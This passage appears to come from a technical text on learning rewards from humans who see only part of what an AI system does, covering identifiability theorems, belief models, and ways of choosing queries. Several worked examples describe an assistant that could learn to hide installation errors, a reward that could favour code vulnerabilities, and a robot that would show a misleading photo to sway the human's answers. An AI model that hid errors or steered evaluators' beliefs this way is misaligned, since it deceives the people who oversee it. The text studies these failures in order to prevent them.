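It can then solve for the rewards. We can set the hall's reward to 0 and call the other two n and s. When the robot comes out at the third step, she knows it visited both rooms and expects n + s, which is −3. When it comes out at the second step, she expects n/3 + 2s/3, which is −0.67. Only n = −4 and s = 1 satisfy both equations.

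Theorem 5.2 of Lang and colleagues combines the two conditions. Suppose the human follows the belief-aware answer model, and the robot knows B and how often she would choose each observation over each other one. Then a return function G̃ fits her answers exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ lies in both ker B and im Γ. They call this overlap, ker B ∩ im Γ, the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, her answers determine the return function up to a constant, just as they would with a full view.

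To see why, suppose the robot inverts the sigmoid and obtains B·G up to a constant. A return function G̃ that fits must satisfy B·G̃ = B·G + c. Each row of B sums to one, so subtracting c from every return also subtracts c from each of her expected returns. The remaining difference, G̃ − G − c, is therefore in ker B. It is also in im Γ, because G, G̃ and the constant c all come from rewards. The constant does because all trajectories have the same length, so giving every state the same reward gives every trajectory the same return. Conversely, adding a G′ from the ambiguity leaves her expected returns unchanged, and adding c shifts them all equally, so neither affects her choices.

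Small changes to the house can make her answers ambiguous. If someone locks the door between the nursery and the study, the robot can no longer visit both. Suppose she now thinks the two rooms are equally likely whenever the robot comes out at the second step. Her answers then reveal only that n and s average −1.5. The true rewards, −4 for waking the child and 1 for watering the plants, fit this, but so do the same values swapped. If the robot could later choose its starting room, it would choose the study under the true rewards and the nursery under the swapped ones.

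The ambiguity is more serious than potential shaping because it can leave the robot unsure what to do, whereas shaping only leaves it unsure about differences in reward that don't affect its behaviour.

Knowing the human's beliefs may not make the robot behave better. A full-view robot assigns a return of 1.8 to both a grasp and a hover, so it has no reason to prefer hovering. A belief-aware robot that settles on returns of 1 for a grasp and 9 for a hover will hover every time. Lang and colleagues also construct an example in which some return functions that fit the human's answers lead to worse behaviour than ignoring her partial view. They suggest looking for learning algorithms that favour safe return functions among those that fit, or that act cautiously while several still fit.

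The robot can sometimes learn the return function without ambiguity even when the human's view is unclear. Suppose two trajectories have returns of 2 and 0, and the human always assigns 80% probability to the one that occurred and 20% to the other. She then expects returns of 1.6 and 0.4, a difference of 1.2. A robot that knows about the 80% can divide by 0.6 to recover the true difference of 2. Lang and colleagues show that the return function can remain identifiable even if the robot doesn't know what she observed on each occasion. Their result assumes that the robot could in principle undo the effect of the noise in her observations, that she reasons by Bayes' rule, and that she rules out no trajectory in advance.

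### The two installation examples

When the software assistant installs CUDA successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant was hiding errors. The user's answers therefore reveal only the average return of these two outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Both have a true return of 11. If she thinks they are equally likely, returns of 6 for a success with logging and 16 for a success with errors hidden fit her answers just as well.

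In the earlier case with p = 0.5 and r = 1, logging errors is worth 3.5 under the true returns and hiding them is worth 3. Under the alternative returns, logging is worth 1 and hiding is worth 5.5. Even with a correct belief model, the assistant could settle on the alternative returns and hide its errors.

The NumPy example has no ambiguity, even though a log with no message about NumPy can mean either that the assistant stopped early or that it installed the package quietly. The return the user expects for that log would stay the same if the return for one of these cases rose and the return for the other fell by the right amount. Lang and colleagues show that no rewards for individual states could produce such a change. The structure of the task provides the information missing from the log, as it does in the example of the house with the unlocked door.

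### Small errors in the belief model

A robot will never know B exactly. Theorem 5.4 of Lang and colleagues shows that small errors in B lead to small errors in the inferred return function, provided that the true B leaves no ambiguity. They assume that the robot picks the return function whose predicted expectations come closest to the human's actual ones. If its error in B is at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, then

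‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q

where the bars measure the size of a matrix or a list of returns. Q is a polynomial in two numbers that depend on B and Γ, and one of these numbers grows very large when B is close to having an ambiguity. Lang and colleagues also derive a limit on how much worse the robot's policy can be as a result.

A small error in the robot's estimate of the human's beliefs can cause a large error in the reward it infers. In the house with the unlocked door, suppose the human gives the nursery a probability of 33.3% and the robot assumes 34.3%. The robot then infers a reward of about −4.16 for the nursery, close to the true −4. If she instead gives the nursery 49% and the robot assumes 48%, its estimate is also off by one percentage point, but it infers −2.75, an error of 1.25. At exactly 50%, both of her expectations depend only on n + s, so the ambiguity returns and the theorem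 no longer applies.

The theorem covers errors in the robot's model of the human's beliefs. It assumes her choice frequencies are known, so errors from having few answers, or from choices that don't follow the sigmoid, are additional.

### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré describe the human's belief about a trajectory as a list of feature strengths, which she weights the same way as the true ones. Unlike the expected features described earlier, these strengths don't have to be an average over possible trajectories, so she may believe in combinations of features that never occur. She can also have preferences about a trajectory as a whole, because the return doesn't have to be a sum of rewards for states. The earlier model, with its matrix B, is a special case in which the features are the steps from one state to the next.

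The robot first looks for weights that explain the human's feedback, then uses them to calculate the returns of all trajectories. The ambiguity consists of the differences between the return functions that such weights can produce. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if there are no such differences. One sufficient condition is that the robot can build the true feature list of every possible trajectory by adding and subtracting multiples of the lists she believes they have. This can hold even if her beliefs are wrong, as long as they vary in enough ways.

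Their simplest example is a robot that writes stories for a child called Alice. The robot knows that children care about four features, but not how much Alice cares about each. It shows her four stories, and she perceives their features correctly.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
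| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The fourth story has the same features as two copies of the second, plus one more unit of non-linear storytelling. Two copies of the second would rate 2 and the fourth rates 4, so that unit must be worth 2. The second story then shows that moral lessons are worth −1, the first that rule-breaking is worth −2, and the third that scariness is worth 1. Alice likes scariness and non-linear storytelling, and dislikes rule-breaking and moral lessons. The robot can now predict her rating of any story whose features it knows.

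Four ratings are enough only if they are exact. If Alice had mistakenly given the fourth story a 5, an error of one point, every weight would have changed by one, giving −1, 3, 2 and −2.

The example also relies on ratings, which provide more information than comparisons. Lang and Forré assume numerical feedback to keep the theory simple, and treat choices separately for a special case. If Alice only compared the four stories, the robot would learn the differences between her ratings but not their level. Weights of −3, 1, 0 and 1 would fit every comparison because they would raise all four ratings by one, but they would wrongly imply that she likes moral lessons. This error matters because other stories' ratings could change by a different amount. The rating of a fifth story with only a moral lesson would rise by two, so comparing it with the others would distinguish these weights from Alice's.

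Knowledge about which weights are possible can replace an observation. Suppose the robot never shows Alice the third story, the only scary one, but knows that children who like scariness dislike moral lessons to the same degree. From her ratings of the other three stories, it can work out that moral lessons have a weight of −1 and infer that scariness has a weight of 1. If Alice is an exception to the rule, the robot will infer the wrong weight for scariness and won't be able to detect the error from those three ratings.

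### A vulnerability that nobody notices

In the next example, a human evaluator who makes mistakes rates blocks of code. The features that matter are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One of the four blocks she sees is valid code with a vulnerability, but she doesn't think any of the four contains one.

Her ratings then reveal nothing about her feelings toward vulnerabilities, because in her mind none of the blocks has one. The robot can give vulnerabilities any weight and still predict all her ratings. Lang and Forré point out that it could even learn to treat them as desirable. Having her rate the same blocks again, even more carefully, would not help.

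One more block removes the ambiguity. It is also valid and has a vulnerability, but this time she notices it. She believes the two blocks differ only in the vulnerability, so the difference between her ratings is the weight of a vulnerability. If validity is worth 2 and a vulnerability −10, she rates the block where she missed the vulnerability 2 and the other −8.

The robot learns the right weight because it knows that she missed the vulnerability in the first block, not because she has become any better at judging that block. A full-view robot would assume that she had noticed both vulnerabilities. It would see two blocks with the same features and ratings of 2 and −8, and would fit their average, −3. After subtracting 2 for validity, it would estimate the weight of a vulnerability at −5, half the correct value. If she missed nine vulnerabilities for every one she found, the estimate would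 shrink to −1.

This method needs at least one example that she understands. If she can't recognise a certain kind of vulnerability in any code, its believed strength is zero everywhere, and her ratings can't reveal its weight.

### Belief models that are only good enough

The robot doesn't know which features a person has in mind, so Lang and Forré define when another belief model can substitute for the person's. In their definition, one model covers another if, for every return function the second allows, the first can reproduce both the true returns and the person's feedback. If the robot's model covers the person's and is complete, the robot can infer the right return function from the feedback without using the person's features.

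Suppose a human assigns −5 to spilt coffee, wherever it lands. The robot's model has separate features for coffee on the desk and coffee on the floor, and giving each a weight of −5 reproduces her returns. The robot also has to represent her beliefs. If she thinks there is a 20% chance of a spill, its numbers for desk and floor have to add up to 20%, but it doesn't matter how it divides them. More generally, Lang and Forré show that a model covers hers if a single linear map turns the robot's features into the human's and the robot's representation of her beliefs into her actual beliefs.

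A model with more features is more likely to cover the human's, but it may leave more ambiguity. If the robot always assigns 10% each to the desk and the floor, the human's feedback reveals only the sum of the two weights. The robot could settle on 0 for the desk and −10 for the floor, and then pour coffee over the desk because it assigns no penalty to doing so. Lang and Forré prove that a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers.

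The robot can avoid this by requiring the two weights to be equal, if it knows that the human treats desk and floor alike. Lang and Forré analyse a case in which the human's features stay the same under symmetries of the environment. In that case, a model that allows only symmetric reward functions removes an ambiguity that remains when all reward functions are allowed.

Using very few features doesn't solve the problem either. A model with the single feature "goodness" fits any human perfectly, but to use it the robot would have to know how good each trajectory is, which is what it was trying to learn. So a belief model is useful only if it is easier to specify than the return function.

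### Building belief models from foundation models

Lang and Forré propose to get the features from foundation models, large neural networks that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. Such a network turns its input into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. The robot would use one representation for what happened in a trajectory. It would use a second, from a network adapted to mimic the human evaluator, for what she believes happened. It would learn weights that predict her feedback from the second representation, then apply the same weights to the first. In the coding example, she approves of a block of code because she thinks it is safe. The robot would learn that she likes code she believes is safe, and would then reward code that is actually safe.

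The hope that such a model would cover a person's beliefs comes from research on sparse autoencoders, which translate a network's internal representation into features that people can interpret. The translation is linear, as covering requires. But a particular evaluator may not use those features, and covering also requires the translation to match her beliefs.

The paper is theoretical, and Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary. Imitating her mistakes may be the hardest part to get right. A network could learn to predict that she will approve of a block while its representation still includes the vulnerability. The robot would then attribute her approval to code with a vulnerability, just as a full-view robot does. To work as intended, the network has to represent the block as she sees it, and good predictions of her ratings don't guarantee this.

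Completeness is also hard to achieve with so many features. If a representation has 4,000 numbers and trajectories vary in all of them, the evaluator's believed representations must also vary in 4,000 independent ways, unless the robot knows something about the weights in advance. If her answers are noisy, the robot would need many more than 4,000 observations. The robustness theorem suggests that directions in which her beliefs vary only slightly are also a problem.

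### When the robot has to learn her beliefs too

The robot could try to learn the human's beliefs from the same answers it uses to learn her preferences. In the house with the unlocked door, suppose that, apart from her rewards, it knows everything except w, the probability she gives to its having been in the nursery when it comes out at the second step. If w is one third, her answers imply rewards of −4 for the nursery and 1 for the study. If w is two thirds, they imply 1 for the nursery and −4 for the study. Both explanations predict every answer equally well, so the robot can't tell whether she wants the plants watered or the child woken. It could ask her directly which room she thought it had been in.

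The same problem affects the way she chooses. Someone who usually picks the option with the higher return behaves exactly like someone with the opposite preferences who usually picks the option with the lower return, because changing the sign of both β and G leaves β · (G₁ − G₂) unchanged. Lang and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) for the general result that a robot can't learn both how a human chooses and what she values without further assumptions. Preferring the simpler explanation is unlikely to be enough, since these two differ only by a pair of minus signs. Assuming that β is positive rules out the second explanation, and nearly everyone makes this assumption without stating it.

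The result doesn't rule out learning beliefs and preferences together if the robot has some outside information about either. For example, it may already know that she values grasping a ball at 2 and everything else in that task at 0. If she then picks the clip of the hovering hand over a plain miss 86% of the time, she must be about 90% sure that it shows a grasp. The robot could then film the hand near a kitchen knife from the same angle. If she picks the hovering clip only 29% of the time, she expects a return of −0.9, so if she is again 90% sure that she sees a grasp, grasping the knife is worth −1 to her. This works only if she is as easily fooled about knives as about balls.

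The robot could also sometimes give her a full view. With cameras in the nursery and the study, her comparisons would reveal both rewards, and her answers without the cameras would then reveal w. In this house the robot would no longer need w, because it would already know the rewards. Her beliefs are worth learning when they carry over to other situations that nobody can show her in full. Lang and colleagues mention mixing full observations, which are hard to provide, with partial ones, which are easy to provide, as an alternative to modelling the human's beliefs.

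The robot could also ask only about cases she can judge. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* lists this among the existing responses to unreliable annotators, along with giving them an AI assistant or relying mainly on feedback from AI, and says it is unclear how practical any of these are at scale. In the feature model, easy questions would be enough if the cases varied in enough ways. Her beliefs about the features are true in easy cases, so the robot needs no separate account of them, and with enough variation the weights it learns from those cases carry over to the hard ones. For example, a robot could learn from obvious vulnerabilities how much she dislikes them, and apply that weight to vulnerabilities she would have missed. It would have to find those by itself, and it would have to be right that she cares about both kinds equally.

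## Choosing which question to ask

When two return functions predict the same answers to every question, no choice of questions can tell them apart. Otherwise, choosing questions well can save the human a lot of time, provided the robot scores its questions with the right answer model.

### Volume removal

One popular score for a query is volume removal. When the robot updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule, the new probabilities add up to less than one until it rescales them, and the missing part is the volume that the answer removed. The robot asks the query that it expects to remove the most. If P(q) is the probability of answer q, averaged over the robot's hypotheses, the expected volume is

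V = 1 − Σ P(q)²

where the sum runs over the possible answers.

With two options, V reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the robot considers both answers equally likely. This happens when half of its hypotheses predict one answer and half predict the other, which makes the question a good one. But it also happens when the two options are identical and the human has to pick at random. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a query made of K copies of one trajectory always gets the highest possible score, 1 − 1/K.

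They point out that volume removal has still worked well in practice, and attribute this to the difficulty of the search. The score has many local peaks, and the computer usually stops at one of them before it finds the useless query. A more thorough search could therefore make the method worse. The queries the method does find are often hard to answer because the options are almost equally good.

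### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues recommend information gain instead, which subtracts the human's own uncertainty:

I = H(answer) − average of H(answer | hypothesis)

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which equals 1 when p = 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term measures how unsure the robot is about what she will answer. The second measures how unsure it would still be about her answer if it knew her reward, averaged over its hypotheses. The difference is how much the robot expects to learn about the reward.

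The table compares the coffee robot's earlier question, about a short route over the laptop and a longer one around it, with a question that shows the short route twice.

| Question | Volume removal | Robot's uncertainty | Her own uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route or long route? | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Short route or short route? | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Volume removal slightly favours the useless question, while information gain gives it the lowest possible score. Information gain also favours easy questions without needing a separate term for difficulty, because a question the human finds hard has a large second term, which lowers its score. The two scores take about the same amount of computation.

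The robot picks its questions one at a time, without planning ahead. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this still gathers information efficiently if the list of possible questions is finite and the robot computes the information gains accurately. For example, about 23 questions chosen this way provide at least 90% of the information in the best possible set of ten.

The robot can also subtract a cost, such as the time the human needs to answer, from each query's information gain. It should then stop asking once every remaining query's cost exceeds its information gain. Someone has to decide how many bits a minute of the human's time is worth, and Bıyık and colleagues chose the corresponding number in their cost function using simulated users. Their function favours pairs of trajectories that differ mainly in one feature, which may be easier to interpret.

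The second term of the formula comes entirely from the answer model. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as this model, and they use a full-view model. It can represent a human who finds two options equally good, but not one who can't see the difference between a good option and a bad one.

### Trajectories that look alike

The robot can account for the human's partial view by using the belief-aware answer model to calculate the probabilities in the usual formula for information gain. In this model, the true trajectories affect the human's answer only through what she observes. If two trajectories look identical to her, comparing either of them with a third is the same question.

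In a constructed example, a robot tidying a desk finds a letter. It can leave the letter on the desk (a), put it in the top drawer (b) or put it in the bottom drawer (c). The human can see whether the letter is still on the desk, but the drawers are closed, so b and c look the same to her.

She keeps her letters in one of the drawers and never opens the other. A letter is worth 2 in the right drawer, −2 in the wrong one, and 0 on the desk. The robot doesn't know which drawer is right and gives each a probability of 50%. It shows her two pictures of the desk, one for a and one for b, and asks which result she prefers.

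With β = 1, a full-view robot expects her to pick b with probability 0.88 if the top drawer is the right one and 0.12 if it isn't. The robot's uncertainty about her answer is 1 bit and hers is 0.53 bits, so it expects to gain 0.47 bits of information.

But suppose she thinks the letter is equally likely to be in either drawer. She then expects a value of 0 from each picture and picks at random, whichever drawer is the right one, so the true information gain is zero. The full-view robot still becomes 88% sure of the top drawer if she picks b, and 88% sure of the bottom one if she picks a. After ten such questions, there is a 75% chance that it is at least 98% sure of one drawer, which is as likely to be the wrong one as the right one.

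The robot would do even worse if it could choose any pair.

| Question | Gain the full-view robot expects | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| a or b? | 0.47 | 0 |
| a or c? | 0.47 | 0 |
| b or c? | 0.87 | 0 |

The full-view robot would start with "b or c?", because it thinks the difference in value is 4 instead of 2. The human would see two identical pictures of a desk without a letter. Choosing questions by information gain keeps a robot from showing her the same trajectory twice, but a robot with a full-view answer model can still show her two trajectories that look identical to her.

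The robot could detect this mistake by repeating the question. If the human could see the drawers, her two answers would match 96% of the time, but because she is guessing, they match only half the time. Repetition doesn't help with the robot hand that hovers in front of the ball, because she is confident that she sees a grasp and will usually give the same answer again.

### Showing her something first

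Before asking, the robot could show her a slightly blurred photo of the letter in the top drawer. Suppose this makes her 90% sure that the letter is there. She then expects 0.9 · 2 − 0.1 · 2 = 1.6 from option b if the top drawer is the right one, and −1.6 if it is the wrong one. She picks b with probability 0.83 in the first case and 0.17 in the second, so her answer to "a or b?" provides 0.35 bits. It would provide 0.47 bits if she were certain, but her remaining doubt makes her choice less reliable.

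The photo takes time to look at, and the robot can take the photo only if it knows where the letter is. It can account for both drawbacks in its score. But it also has to score the photo and the question together, because neither alone reveals anything about which drawer she uses. A robot that scored one step at a time would rate neither as useful.

Asking about her beliefs can raise the same difficulty. Suppose she has formed an opinion about where the letter went, and the robot thinks it equally likely that she is 90% sure of the top drawer or 90% sure of the bottom one. The robot then learns nothing about the right drawer from her preference between a and b, because it doesn't know which drawer she favored when she answered. It also learns nothing about the right drawer from asking only "which drawer do you think it is in?" From both answers together, it learns 0.35 bits. The guarantee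 for choosing questions one at a time doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that a question never becomes more useful after the robot has heard other answers.

A more serious problem is that the robot chooses what she sees. Suppose the letter is in the top drawer, but the robot also has a sharp old photo of a similar letter in the bottom drawer, which would make her 99% sure the letter is there. She would then expect 1.96 from option b if the bottom drawer is the right one, and −1.96 if it is the wrong one. The robot knows she is mistaken and can correct for it, so her answer gives it 0.46 bits of information.

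The misleading photo therefore scores higher than the honest one, and a robot that maximises information gain would use it. The score rewards the robot for making her sure of something, whether or not it is true, and doesn't count the harm of leaving her with a false belief about where her letter is. Replacing information gain with a score based on the robot's later decisions wouldn't fix this, since a more decisive answer also helps the robot decide where to put the next letter.

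The method can also backfire. If she notices that the photo is old and correctly concludes that the letter is in the top drawer, the robot will interpret her answer backwards. If she is then 90% sure of the top drawer, there is an 83% chance that the robot becomes 88% sure of the wrong one.

A designer could require the robot to show the current contents of both drawers before every such question, so that it couldn't choose which facts to reveal. In larger tasks, the robot can't show everything, so it could still mislead the human by choosing which true facts to show. The designer would then need a rule for what to show that doesn't depend on which answer the robot finds most useful.

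### Describing the outcomes

The robot can avoid the issue of where the letter is by asking about hypothetical outcomes: "Would you rather find your letter in the top drawer or on the desk?" She doesn't have to work out what happened, because the question specifies what to assume. If she accepts the assumption, the belief-aware and full-view models make the same prediction, and the question is worth 0.47 bits. "Top drawer or bottom drawer?" is worth 0.87 bits. The robot doesn't need to have put a letter in either drawer, and it makes no claim about where the letter is now.

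Describing outcomes can remove some of the ambiguity that would remain after any number of questions about observations. In the CUDA installation example, the user's answers were consistent with a return of 11 for every successful installation, but also with returns of 6 when error messages are on and 16 when they are off. The assistant could describe the two cases and ask which she prefers. If both are worth 11, she picks at random, and if they are worth 6 and 16, she almost always picks the case with messages off. If the two possibilities are equally likely beforehand, one answer provides about 0.31 bits of information about which is correct.

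A complete description of a trajectory would be too long to read, so the robot has to choose which features to mention. The human fills in the rest from her own beliefs. If the robot asks about the top drawer without saying that it is locked, she may answer as if she could open it. The robot also chooses the wording, which gives it another way to influence her.

People may also not know what they want until they see it, as *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* points out. The paper cites an earlier study by some of the same researchers, in which people thought they wanted an autonomous car that drove like them but actually wanted a more defensive one. A written question about driving style might have recorded the preference they thought they had. The robot could check for this by both describing some outcomes and showing them in full, then comparing the answers.

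### Asking for reasons

After a comparison, the robot can ask which feature was most responsible for the human's choice. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* calls this a feature query, and models the answer as

P(feature i) ∝ exp(β_f · θᵢ · |φᵢ(s₁) − φᵢ(s₂)|)

where θᵢ is the weight she gives to the feature, φᵢ is its strength in each trajectory, and β_f sets how reliably she names the most important feature. The robot multiplies this probability by the probability of her choice, and updates its beliefs with the product. The formula is suitable only if the designer defines the features so that she wants more of each. If a feature has a negative weight, she becomes less likely to name it the more it matters.

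Asking for reasons can help even a robot with a full-view answer model. In the earlier robot-hand example, the human chose the hovering clip. That choice had a probability of 0.5 under the grasp hypothesis (a weight of 2 for grasping and 0 for hovering) and 0.88 under the hovering hypothesis (0 for grasping and 2 for hovering), so it shifted the robot's belief toward the hovering hypothesis, which was wrong.

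Now suppose the robot asks for her reason and she answers "the grasp". With β_f = 1, this answer has a probability of 0.12 under the hovering hypothesis and 0.5 under the grasp hypothesis. The second probability is 0.5 because the full-view robot knows that neither clip shows a grasp and so can't predict which feature she will name. The choice and the reason together have a probability of 0.25 under the grasp hypothesis and about 0.10 under the hovering hypothesis, so the robot now correctly shifts its belief toward the grasp hypothesis.

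A belief-aware robot could learn more from the same answer. It could infer from her reason both that she values grasping and that she thought there was a grasp, and the second inference would help it interpret her other answers about clips from that camera.

Feature queries require features that the human can understand and the robot can put into words. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* acknowledges that this won't always be possible, particularly when a neural network has learned the features from raw data. If her real reason isn't among the features the robot offers, she has to choose a wrong one or decline to answer.

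### Asking about reward functions

The robot can also ask the human to compare reward functions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is designing an assistant to buy plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She first tells the assistant to minimise the price. It picks a bad $6 flight, so she adds a penalty for stops. It then picks the right flight, for $7, and she thinks she has finished. But she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, and the assistant later buys one.

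The assistant could infer from her final reward function only that the $7 flight was the best one available. To learn more, it can ask her to choose between two reward functions that would each lead it to buy a worse flight. The first leads to the $6 flight and the second to a daytime flight for $8. Her choice of the second shows that the penalty for overnight flights should be larger than the difference in price.

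The method assumes that she prefers the reward function whose behaviour she likes best, with the usual allowance for error:

P(w | R, query) ∝ exp(β · average return of the behaviour w produces, according to R)

Here w is one of the reward functions in the query and R is the human's true reward. The robot chooses the query with the highest information gain about R. In another version, the human adjusts the weights of one or a few features, perhaps with sliders, while the robot keeps the others fixed. This lets the robot ask about hundreds of reward functions at once.

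If the human judges a reward function by watching the behaviour it produces, she can misjudge it for the same reasons she might misjudge any behaviour. For example, a reward function that leads the robot to hide errors may look better to her than one that leads it to show them. If she understands the features, she can avoid this problem by setting the weights without watching any behaviour. However, this loses much of the advantage of reward learning, because people are better at judging behaviour than at designing rewards. Mindermann and colleagues make this point, and designed their queries so that the human could always answer by looking at the resulting behaviour.

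The method also can't infer the weight of a feature that never appears in the environment the queries refer to. If none of the available flights were overnight, her choices between them wouldn't show how she feels about overnight flights. Mindermann and colleagues tested the method only with simulated users, and assumed that people answer a query with many options as reliably as one with few.

### Letting her decline to answer

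Forcing the human to choose when she has no preference gives the robot misleading data. Bıyık and colleagues therefore add the answer "about equal". They assume that she notices a difference in returns only if it is large enough compared with a threshold δ:

P(first preferred) = σ(G₁ − G₂ − δ)

P(about equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) · P(first preferred) · P(second preferred)

If two options have equal returns and δ = 1, the human calls them about equal 46% of the time and picks each one 27% of the time.

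This only partly protects a full-view robot, whose mistakes become rarer but larger. In the letter example, suppose she thinks both drawers are equally likely and δ = 1. She answers "about equal" to "a or b?" 46% of the time. The robot considers this answer equally likely under both hypotheses, so it correctly learns nothing about the drawers. But when she picks a or b, the robot assumes she noticed a clear difference and becomes 94% sure of one drawer, compared with 88% when "about equal" isn't an option.

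"About equal" also doesn't distinguish a person who doesn't care from one who can't see. If she gave an answer such as "I can't tell what happened", the robot would know to show her the drawer before asking again. But she can give this answer only if she knows that something is missing from her view.

*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* tested, in simulations of driving preferences, whether it helps to let the user answer "I don't know" when asked which feature explains her choice. The simulated user gave this answer when all the features contributed about equally, and the robot then used only the choice itself. For one set of true weights, the probability that the robot gave to these weights after 40 queries, averaged over 100 runs, was 0.016 when the user could decline and 0.012 when she could not.

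The researchers then included the "I don't know" option in the robot's method for choosing queries, so that it could avoid questions the user would decline. They expected this to help, but the probability fell to 0.003, about the same as without any feature queries. They suspected that the volume-removal score works poorly with this model of the user. They didn't test whether information gain would do better, so it is unclear whether a robot should consider "I don't know" answers when choosing its questions.

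### Learning what matters for a decision

A robot that chooses questions by information gain treats all uncertainty about the reward as equally important. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where this wastes half the questions. A robot collects food for a human and can ask her to rate an apple, some corn, a cherry and a pear. It can take only four steps, which leaves two routes that might be the best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

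Lindner and colleagues therefore measure the information gained about a difference in returns. The robot first looks for the two plausible policies, π₁ and π₂, whose difference in expected return is most uncertain. It then chooses the query with the highest

I(J(π₁) − J(π₂); answer)

where J is the expected return. They considered measuring the information gained about which policy is best, but this would spend questions on choosing between policies that are almost equally good.

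The value of information goes further and measures how much the answer is expected to improve the robot's decision:

VOI = Σ P(q) · max E[G(x) | q] − max E[G(x)]

In both terms, the robot chooses the option x that maximises the expected return, after hearing answer q in the first and without asking in the second. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) uses the value of information to decide when to interrupt a human with a question about the robot's next action. The robot asks the most valuable question it has found if that question's value exceeds a threshold, and otherwise carries on with the task.

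Myers and colleagues simplify the computation in two ways. They calculate the value of an action as if the robot will later know exactly what the human wants, which overestimates the value of acting without asking. They also ignore that the robot could ask more questions later, which underestimates that value. They argue that these errors partly cancel out, because the robot will probably ask when its uncertainty starts to matter.

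Valuing each question separately can still make the robot stop too early. In the letter example, suppose the robot is 97% sure of the top drawer, and the human can see where the letter is. If she answers against the top drawer, its probability falls to 81%, so the robot would use that drawer anyway. The question therefore has no value by this measure, although it provides 0.06 bits of information. Two such answers would lower the probability to 37% and change the decision.

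Both information gain and the value of information require probabilities for the possible rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, do without them. They start with the set F of all reward functions that fit the feedback so far, and define its uninformativeness as the loss the robot can't rule out even if it chooses as cautiously as possible:

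U(F) = min over x of (max over R in F of L(R, x))

L(R, x) is the loss from choosing x when the true reward is R. In one example, a robot has to estimate how strongly Alice prefers one policy to another. Her feedback implies only that the difference is between −0.62 and 1.02. The robot estimates the midpoint, 0.2, so it can be wrong by at most 0.82. If it had picked an arbitrary reward function that fits her feedback, as most methods do, its error could have been up to twice as large.

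The worst-case gain of a question is the smallest reduction in U that any of its possible answers would bring:

W = min over q of (U(F) − U(F with answer q))

Lazzati and Metelli also call this reduction "information gain", but it has the units of the loss, not bits. They propose using it to choose questions but don't test it.

The three scores can each rank a different question highest. In another constructed example, a robot has to make three decisions about a desk: which side to put the lamp on, whether to sort the papers by date or by topic, and which of two notebooks to throw away. For each decision, it knows the probability of the less likely preference and how bad a wrong choice would be. The human always answers correctly, and the robot can't randomise its choices.

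| Question | Less likely preference | Cost of a wrong choice | Information gain | Value of information | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on the left or right? | 50% | 1 | **1.00** | 0.5 | 1 |
| Papers by date or topic? | 30% | 4 | 0.88 | **1.2** | 4 |
| Which notebook to throw away? | 2% | 20 | 0.14 | 0.4 | **20** |

A robot that maximises information gain asks about the lamp, because that is what it knows least about, even though a mistake there hardly matters. If it maximises the value of information, it asks about the papers, where the probability of a mistake times its severity is highest. If it maximises the worst-case gain, it asks about the notebooks, and would do so even if the probability of a mistake were one in a million.

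The value of information is the most direct measure of a question's usefulness when the robot knows which decisions it will face and has reasonable probabilities. Information gain is more useful when the robot will use the reward for many tasks that are not yet known. The worst-case gain suits decisions where a rare mistake would be unacceptable, or where the probabilities are little more than guesses.

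All three scores can fail if the robot has the wrong answer model. Lazzati and Metelli's framework allows for error-free comparisons, where each answer rules out every reward function that contradicts it. In the letter example, a full-view robot that hears "a" in reply to "a or b?" would rule out the top drawer. If she is guessing, the robot rules out the correct drawer half the time, and no later answer can restore it. A belief-aware robot would rule out neither drawer, because under its model both hypotheses predict a tie. Lazzati and Metelli warn that a stricter assumption about feedback reduces the error a robot can measure, but may add an error it can't.

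The value of information can be just as misleading. A full-view robot with one more letter to put away expects asking "a or b?" to improve the result by 1.52, because her answer would make it 88% sure of the right drawer. In fact, her answer doesn't improve the result, so asking wastes her time. If the robot first shows her the honest photo, the question is worth 1.33. The robot should show the photo and ask if the combined penalty for doing both is less than 1.33, and otherwise leave the letter on the desk.

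## When asking is one action among others

A robot that only scores questions needs a separate rule for when to stop asking and start working. In an assistance game, the robot chooses between asking and every other action, and it asks only when doing so increases the reward it shares with the human.

### From a game for two to a planning problem

An assistance game consists of the possible states, the actions open to each player, the probabilities of moving between states, and a shared reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The reward depends on the state s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and a goal θ that only the human knows. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) studies a version in which the human acts first at each step and the robot sees her action before choosing its own. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected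 return.

The robot's side becomes simpler if it takes the human's policy as given. Suppose it knows π_H(a | s, θ), the probability that she takes action a in state s if her goal is θ. It can then treat her as part of the environment. What remains is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single agent that plans without seeing the whole state. The hidden part is θ. Each time she acts, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about θ from b to b′, with π_H as the probability of her action. It then chooses the action that achieves the maximum in

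V(s, b) = max E[R + γV(s′, b′)]

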